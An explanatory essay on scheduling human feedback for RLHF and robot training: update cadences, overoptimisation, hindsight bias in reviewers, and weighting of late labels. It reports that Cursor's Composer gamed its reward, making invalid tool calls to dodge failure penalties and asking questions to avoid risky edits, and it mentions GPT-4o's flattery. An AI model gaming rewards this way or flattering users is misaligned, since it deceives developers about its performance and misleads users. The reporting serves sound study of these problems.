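According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), two influential early language model projects typically deployed a new model to paid workers each week and collected new comparisons of its replies.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected feedback and trained models in repeated rounds. As the models improved, so did the replies that workers compared. A model trained with these rounds also did better than an earlier one trained without them, but it had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the rounds may not explain all of the improvement.

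*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches. It explains that a reward model can quickly become less accurate once the chat model's replies change, so Meta collected comparisons on the latest version of the chat model before each new round of training.

Meta also had problems when it relied too heavily on recent material. It trained the third version of the chat model only on replies that the second version produced and the reward model selected. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best replies from all earlier versions. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

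### Training against an outdated reward model

The reward model lets the policy keep training between reviews, but its scores become less reliable as the policy changes and its outputs become less like the ones people labelled. Training then favours outputs that the reward model overrates, so the scores keep rising while the true quality falls, a problem called *overoptimisation*.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much repeated labelling helps by running four rounds with a small language model. A larger reward model replaced the human labellers and also measured true quality. With only one round of labels, quality eventually collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point. Quality held up much better with repeated rounds, though the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimisation remained.

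The researchers also compared three ways of using the accumulated labels. Training the reward model on all of them worked best, but this also gave it the most data. In a fairer test that kept the amount of data constant, a mixture of old and new labels did slightly better than the newest labels alone, so the old labels were evidently still useful. However, the simulated labeller never changed its standards, whereas human trainers do, as the experiment with the virtual dog showed, so their old labels may be misleading.

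*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared update schedules for a language model with nine billion parameters. A larger model trained on real human feedback chose the preferred reply in each comparison. One method gathered all its labels on the original model's replies. Another retrained every 25,600 comparisons, using replies from the latest version. A third updated after every 64 comparisons. With the same number of labels, the two methods that updated along the way did much better than the first.

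In the most striking result, training with fewer than 20,000 labels worked as well as training with 200,000. That version used fresher feedback, but it also generated sixteen replies to each prompt and selected for judgement the two whose comparison was most uncertain, so the saving didn't come from freshness alone. The method that updated after every 64 comparisons also trained on more pairs of replies per prompt than the slower methods, so the difference between them isn't due to timing alone either. Asghari and colleagues do say that retraining more often brings larger gains, but it also takes more computing because their periodic method starts from scratch each time.

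Other recent work finds that fresh outputs aren't always the best to label. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), researchers trained models in two rounds, using *on-policy* outputs, which come from the model in training, or *off-policy* outputs, which don't. They concluded that off-policy outputs work better early in training and on-policy outputs work better later. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy outputs helped most with mathematics and coding, while off-policy outputs helped more with open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It also reports that mixing the two worked better than using either alone.

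Off-policy outputs can come from a different model, and a better model's replies may teach something that the learner's own replies can't. We therefore can't learn much from either result about labels on the learner's own outdated behaviour. But both results suggest that a developer shouldn't throw out labels merely because the learner's current version didn't produce the outputs.

Slower schedules can also produce steady progress. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind Meta's social chatbots, about one every six weeks. After the public launch, Meta tested each version it released on randomly chosen users for seven days, and seven of the eight increased how much people used the chatbots. Trained annotators supplied the main labels, because users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. More use doesn't necessarily mean better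 replies, and the tests don't show what a faster schedule would have achieved.

### Updating within hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is:

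0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The training method uses a sample of the model's own suggestions to work out how to adjust it. After one adjustment, that sample comes from an outdated version. Reweighting could partly correct for this, but the effective sample size would shrink with every update. Cursor instead releases the new version and collects fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. It handles over 400 million requests a day, so data arrives quickly. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

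Cursor can release a new version of Composer, its model for larger programming tasks, about every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Composer's edits became 2.28% more likely to survive in users' code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are Cursor's own figures, and they compare new models with old ones, not fast updating with slow. Cursor also says that user reactions are a noisy signal and that each update needs a large batch of them. Few developers have enough users to collect that many reactions in five hours.

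Fast updating also gives a model more chances to exploit mistakes in the labels. Composer has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it avoided the penalty when those examples were discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

A second, subtler problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is sometimes right, but the share of replies containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

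Cursor argues that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible when a coding tool stops writing code, but less convincing for faults that users enjoy. Users' ratings helped cause GPT-4o's flattery and then helped hide it.

Frequent training makes such a mistake more harmful. Suppose it takes two days to notice a fault in the labels. A developer who trains once a week will have trained on the faulty labels at most once. A developer on a five-hour cycle will have trained on them about nine times, and each new version will have produced part of the data for the next. Cursor runs a set of tests before each release, but these can miss a fault that nobody thought to test for.

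Correcting the labels may not undo the damage either. When Wolf and colleagues kept training a badly overoptimised policy, it did not recover even with new labels, but restarting each round from the original model worked reliably. A developer who updates every few hours therefore needs to keep older versions and be willing to go back to them.

Cursor's own cycle may have to slow down as its models take on longer tasks. Composer now usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future versions to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They think the feedback will then be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

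## How often should people review, and what should they see?

Cursor's users react to its suggestions as they work, so nobody has to arrange a review. The robot's owner, however, has to set aside time, find the recordings and remember how she scored earlier ones. She would have to do this seven times a week if she reviewed daily, but monthly reviews would leave the robot's bad habits uncorrected for weeks.

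### Balancing overhead against waiting

A simple formula weighs these costs against each other. Shops use the same one to decide how often to reorder stock.

Let C be the fixed cost of a session in hours. It covers only the overhead, because judging the jobs takes about the same time in total however she divides them up. Let T be the number of days between sessions. Suppose waiting costs nothing right after a review, and that the daily loss then grows by k hours each day. Over T days the losses add up to kT²/2, or kT/2 per day on average:

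cost per day = C/T + kT/2

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

best interval = √(2C/k)

With an overhead of 2 hours and a k of 0.25 hours per day squared, the best interval is √16, or 4 days.

| Interval | Overhead per day | Cost of waiting per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.00 hours | 0.13 hours | 2.13 hours |
| 2 days | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
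| 7 days | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| 14 days | 0.14 | 1.75 | 1.89 |

Reviewing weekly costs only 16% more than reviewing at the best interval, so a rough estimate of k is enough. If the estimate is four times too high or too low, the interval is wrong by a factor of two and the total cost is 25% above the minimum.

Forgetting, stale labels and uncorrected faults all contribute to k. The faults are the easiest to estimate. Say the robot picks up a new bad habit every ten days on average, and each habit wastes 0.6 hours of the owner's time a day until the next review. A habit lasts T/2 days on average, so the loss per day is 0.1 × 0.6 × T/2. That adds 0.06 to k. If stale labels add 0.04 and forgetting adds 0.15, the total is the 0.25 used above.

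| Arrangement | k | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judging from memory, robot updated between reviews | 0.25 | 4.0 days |
| Judging from a full record, robot updated between reviews | 0.10 | 6.3 days |
| Judging from a full record, no updates between reviews | 0.06 | 8.2 days |

With a full record, forgetting is no longer a problem, so the owner can wait longer between reviews. All these numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured k for a real system.

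The formula also assumes that the harm from delay grows steadily. Forgetting may not, since the surgeons' ratings held up for three days and then got much worse. If the owner's memory follows the same pattern, four sevenths of her jobs will be more than three days old at each weekly review, and so past the point where ratings get worse, even though the average job is only three and a half days old. The value of k is also unlikely to stay the same. A new robot changes quickly and has more undiscovered faults, so it makes sense to start with frequent reviews and space them out later.

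Frequent reviews also achieve little if nobody acts on them. A developer who updates the robot once a month won't remove a bad habit any sooner by collecting labels every week.

The formula doesn't help with rare, irreversible decisions, because it assumes that damage builds up until a review stops it. If the robot leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove once in 10,000 jobs, the fire does its damage at once, and neither a daily nor a weekly review will prevent the first one. A person has to approve such actions before the robot takes them. If the requests are rare, she's less likely to approve them out of habit.

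### Reminders can make reviewers later

A schedule is useful only if reviewers keep to it, and reminders are an obvious way to encourage that. *Using an Automated Evaluation System to Improve Medical Student Evaluation Response Rate* (Laoteppitaks, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied reminders in an emergency medicine course where students asked a senior doctor or a resident for a written evaluation after each shift. For 48 weeks, staff followed up on missing evaluations manually, usually once a week. For the next 48 weeks, software emailed the evaluator every two days for up to 28 days.

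| Evaluators | Completed, before | Completed, after | Median delay, before | Median delay, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 73.9% | 81.6% | 2.59 days | 2.74 days |
| Residents | 69.4% | 69.6% | 2.67 days | 3.98 days |

Across all 5,747 requests, completion rose from 71.4% to 75.1%, but the evaluations took longer to arrive. Laoteppitaks and colleagues suggest that evaluators may have felt less urgency because they knew another reminder was coming. Alternatively, the reminders may have prompted evaluations that nobody would otherwise have written, and these arrived late. The second explanation doesn't fit the residents well, because their completion rate hardly changed, so there can't have been many extra evaluations to lengthen their median delay.

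The study had no control group, so the residents may have been busier in the second year. It also didn't measure the quality of the evaluations. But about half of the residents' completed evaluations took four days or more, longer than the three days the surgical researchers recommended.

A developer could instead book a fixed session, or close each form after a few days. Reviewers could not then wait for a later reminder, though some labels would be missing.

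### The decision first, the outcome later

At the start of a review, the owner should see the information the robot had when it acted, such as its camera images and instructions. Someone reviewing the shopping chatbot should likewise see its product table. The reviewer should learn the outcome only after committing to a rating.

Forensic examiners have a similar problem. Knowing what a suspect's fingerprint looks like can change what an examiner sees in a smudged print from a crime scene. Under *sequential unmasking*, the examiner analyses the crime-scene print and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's. Examiners can revise the analysis afterwards if they document the changes.

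Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose limiting revisions to an examiner's first analysis. Examiners would record how confident they were in that analysis. If they later wanted to change a confident judgement, a second examiner who didn't know the context might have to check the change, or the rules might forbid it. The paper doesn't test this proposal, but *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because it had wrongly identified a man named Mayfield.

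An experiment on death investigation suggests that the order of information alone may not protect the final judgement. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) gave 252 people in the field four cases of death from a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but the background story and scene photographs pointed to suicide for some participants and to homicide for others. Participants saw one kind of information at a time and gave a verdict after each.

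In one case, 22 people called the death a homicide and 2 called it a suicide after seeing only the autopsy photographs. After the same group read a background that suggested suicide, 3 said homicide and 28 said suicide. Across the four cases, verdicts shifted by 45% when the background came second and by 16% when it came first. These percentages come from the totals for each verdict, so switches in opposite directions cancel out.

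Adding up the final verdicts for all four cases gives the following:

| What the background suggested | Final verdicts, background seen first | Final verdicts, background seen last |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 59 suicide, 20 homicide | 94 suicide, 5 homicide |
| Homicide | 4 suicide, 82 homicide | 6 suicide, 99 homicide |

The background influenced people's final judgements no less when they had already judged the autopsy by itself. The suicide story influenced them more than it did people who had read it first. If the robot's owner rates a job, learns the outcome and then revises her rating, the revised rating may be no better than if she had known the outcome from the start. The software therefore has to save her first rating and stop her from overwriting it.

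Some of the shift was probably justified, because a single gunshot wound often isn't enough to show who fired. The background was also not an outcome in the sense used here. In each group, between a third and just over half of the answers were missing, so the totals may not represent everyone who took part.

The same principle applies to a software agent that writes a report on its own work. *Biased and Biasing* advises detectives to watch camera footage before reading witness statements. A reviewer could similarly read the agent's log before its report. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers a worksheet for planning the order in which to review information, which a developer could adapt.

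### What to do with two ratings

Suppose the owner gives Tuesday's stacking 70 out of 100 before she knows the outcome, and 30 after she learns that the shelf collapsed. The 40-point drop may reflect a useful discovery about the shelf, or it may be outcome bias. The software can ask her what she learned from the collapse that was already true on Tuesday. If she answers that the shelf was visibly cracked, the developer should probably train on the second rating, but the first is safer if she can name only bad luck.

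A developer can also check many pairs of ratings at once. If the owner's first ratings are right on average and she learns sensibly from outcomes, her changes should cancel out over a representative sample. For example, she might rate ten similar jobs 70 each. If she then raises the nine that end well by 3 points each and lowers the one that ends badly by 27, the changes add up to zero. If she lowers the bad one by 50 instead, the average change is −2.3 points, and either she is overreacting to failures or her first ratings were too generous.

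In this check, reviewers who remember their first rating may stick close to it, which would make them look less sensitive to outcomes than they are. Asking a different person for the second rating avoids this problem but takes more time.

### Hiding the outcome is harder than it looks

Even if the recording stops before the outcome, a reviewer may be able to guess it because the case was selected for review. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at each woman's screening image before her later diagnostic one to limit hindsight bias. But they reviewed only *interval cancers*, which are found between one screening and the next, so every woman had cancer. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* acknowledges that its reviewers knew every patient had died.

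Radiologists often examine old images in this way to see whether a cancer was already visible. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening*, compared such verdicts with the scores two radiologists had originally given each image. At least one of the two had found something suspicious in only 21% of the interval cancers that the later panel called missed, compared with 8% of those it didn't.

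The panel's verdicts were therefore related to the original scores, but in most "missed" cases neither original reader had seen anything suspicious. The comparison can't show whether the panel was right about these cases or hindsight made faint marks look obvious. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers called more of the images positive than reviewers who came across them in their routine work.

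One remedy is to mix in cases that ended well. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five radiologists scored 239 old scans without knowing the outcomes. At least two of the five marked something in 43% of the scans from women whose next screening found cancer, and in 48% of the scans from women whose next screening was clear. Without the second group, a developer might have taken the 43% for a rate of missed cancers. The threshold was very low, since it counted marks that the radiologists considered probably benign.

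The radiologists then discussed the scans from women with cancer, this time knowing the outcome, and judged that 19% of the cancers found at the next screening had been missed. This stage used a different definition, so the 19% isn't comparable with the 43%. The researchers limited the influence of hindsight by counting scans that nobody had marked in the first stage as correctly read and leaving them out of the discussion.

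The person who prepares the record can also give away the outcome. In *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues (2019) reviewed births in which the baby had died and similar births in which the baby survived. Two of the four obstetricians didn't know the outcomes, but they worked from summaries written by one of the two who did, and she may have unintentionally emphasised the warning signs.

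All four then agreed on the verdicts in a meeting. They judged the care suboptimal in 7 of 19 deaths and 2 of 29 survivals. Because they decided jointly, we can't tell what the two blinded reviewers would have decided alone. For a robot, software can cut every recording at the same point, and reviewers can submit their ratings before they discuss anything.

Bjellmo and colleagues also asked the blinded reviewers to predict whether each baby had survived. A developer could ask for a similar prediction with the first rating. If the owner later says she knew the shelf would fall, the developer can check that against what she predicted.

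### Random samples and failures

The owner may not have time to review all forty jobs, and could look only at the failures. Hospitals do something similar with *triggers*, which are signs in a patient's record that something may have gone wrong. In *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool*, nurses searched records for 88 triggers and passed a record to the physicians only if a trigger pointed to possible harm. This saves the physicians time, but they miss any harm that doesn't set off a trigger.

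People also comment more usefully on failures. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 88% of supervisors' negative points were specific, compared with 44% of their positive ones. But if a reward model were trained only on failures, its training data would misrepresent the robot's work overall.

A developer can review both failures and a random sample of the rest, then correct for the imbalance:

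weight of a label = 1 / chance that the job was selected for review

Suppose 4 of the week's 40 jobs set off an alarm and deserve a score of 30, while the other 36 deserve 70. The true average is 66. The owner reviews all 4 alarms and 9 of the other jobs, chosen at random. The plain average of her 13 labels is about 58. She saw only a quarter of the jobs without alarms, so counting each of those labels four times brings the average back to 66.

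Weighting can't correct for a kind of job that had no chance of being selected, so the random sample matters even when the alarms are good. If 2% of the jobs without an alarm contain a hidden fault, nine random jobs a week have a 17% chance of including at least one, and over ten weeks the chance rises to 84%. The software should mix the random jobs with those that raised an alarm and not tell the owner which is which, or she'll know that some of the jobs went wrong.

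Reviewers may fail to recognise a bad job even when they review it. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, studied 30 people who judged whether medical care had harmed patients. The median agreement between two reviewers was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers estimated that reviewers recognised 64% of the harmful cases and correctly cleared 83% of the others.

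In that study, nearly half the cases involved harm, so a reviewer who reported harm was usually right. If only 5% of a robot's jobs are bad and its reviewers are just as fallible, a single "bad" label will be right only 17% of the time. If three reviewers independently call the same job bad, they will be right 74% of the time. "Bad" labels are therefore worth checking with a second and third reviewer before training on them.

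### Handling late labels

Some labels will arrive late under any schedule, so the software should record the delay with each label. It should also record whether the reviewer used a recording, whether she knew the outcome, and which version of the robot did the job.

Williams and colleagues recommended giving less weight to late surgical ratings but didn't say how much less. If late labels are noisier but not biased, the standard choice is:

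weight = 1 / (standard deviation of the noise)²

For example, if a developer has 30 prompt labels with a standard deviation of 10 points and 10 late labels with a standard deviation of 20, each late label should count a quarter as much as a prompt one.

| Treatment of the 10 late labels | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| Same weight as the prompt labels | 2.1 points |
| Discarded | 1.8 |
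| A quarter of the weight | 1.75 |

Treating late labels like the others is worse than discarding them. Weighting them correctly is only slightly better than discarding them, so a developer with plenty of timely labels loses little by discarding the late ones.

The weight given to labels should depend on how noisy they are, not on their age. A label that the owner gives three weeks later, using a complete recording, may deserve full weight. Staleness needs a separate correction based on how much the robot's behaviour has changed, as in the calculation of effective sample size.

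If the owner puts off reviewing certain kinds of job, such as dull ones, down-weighting late labels also means the reward model will learn little about them. Comparing the kinds of job reviewed promptly with those reviewed late would reveal this. If late labels are consistently too high or too low, a smaller weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

### An experiment that would settle more of this

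A team with a simulated household robot could test most of these effects together. The simulator can replay each decision many times from the same starting point, and the average result measures the decision's quality without relying on anyone's ratings.

The robot does 400 jobs, and the team collects five kinds of label on each one:

| Kind of label | Time of judgement | Reviewer works from | Outcome |
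|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Within seconds | What she is watching | Hidden |
| Memory, hidden | Five days later | Memory | Hidden |
| Memory, shown | Five days later | Memory | Shown |
| Record, hidden | Five days later | A recording | Hidden |
| Record, shown | Five days later | A recording | Shown |

With three reviewers for each kind of label, every job gets 15 labels, for a total of 6,000. If 150 people take part, each gives 40 labels, eight of each kind. They watch 24 jobs as they happen and rate eight of them immediately. Five days later they rate the other 16 from memory, with a still picture to identify each job, and use recordings to rate 16 jobs they haven't seen. Software assigns the jobs at random, and nobody rates the same job twice. Everyone's view of a job stops before the outcome. When the team reveals an outcome, the software picks it at random from the replays.

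Each person gives every kind of label, so careless reviewers can't make one kind look worse than another, as they may have done among the surgeons. Half of the participants should give their late labels in one sitting and half over several days, with the same average delay, to separate the effect of batching from the effect of lateness. Repeating a few recordings would show how much people's labels drift.

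The team then trains a separate reward model on each kind of label, and uses each model to train a robot from the same starting policy. It should repeat every training run at least five times, because results can vary by chance. Each robot does 4,000 new simulated jobs. If robots succeed about 80% of the time, the difference between two of them has a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points, plus any variation between training runs. The team should decide beforehand to ignore differences below a set size, such as 3 points.

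A study of live feedback and periodic review should compare them twice, once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal hours of reviewers' time. Live observers have to watch at the robot's pace, while people with recordings can skip the parts where nothing happens.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Late labels from a record train as good a robot as live labels | Weekly or less frequent review from recordings |
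| Late labels from memory do as well as those from a record | Weekly review without recordings |
| Labels from memory do worse than those from a record | Recordings, or same-day review where recording is impossible |
| Live labels do better than every kind of late label | Live feedback for this kind of task |
| Labels with the outcome shown do better | Waiting until most outcomes are known |
| Labels with the outcome hidden do better | Recordings that stop early, with no reason to wait for outcomes |

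More than one of these could be true. Showing reviewers the outcome might improve their labels, and so the robot trained on them, when they work from a recording. It might make both worse when they work from memory, because people who remember little of a job may rely on how it ended.

The first stage uses labels on the robot's starting policy, so it leaves out staleness. A second stage could use the best kind of label and let the robot keep learning, with reviews every 1, 4, 7 or 14 days. The team could convert the performance lost by waiting into hours, then plot the hours per day against the review interval. If the points lie on a straight line, its slope is k/2, which gives the team a measured k for the formula. If the loss jumps after a certain number of days, the interval should stay below that number.

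A simulated kitchen has no users to flatter, and few of its outcomes take months to appear. A chatbot developer would therefore still need to compare live and later ratings from real users.
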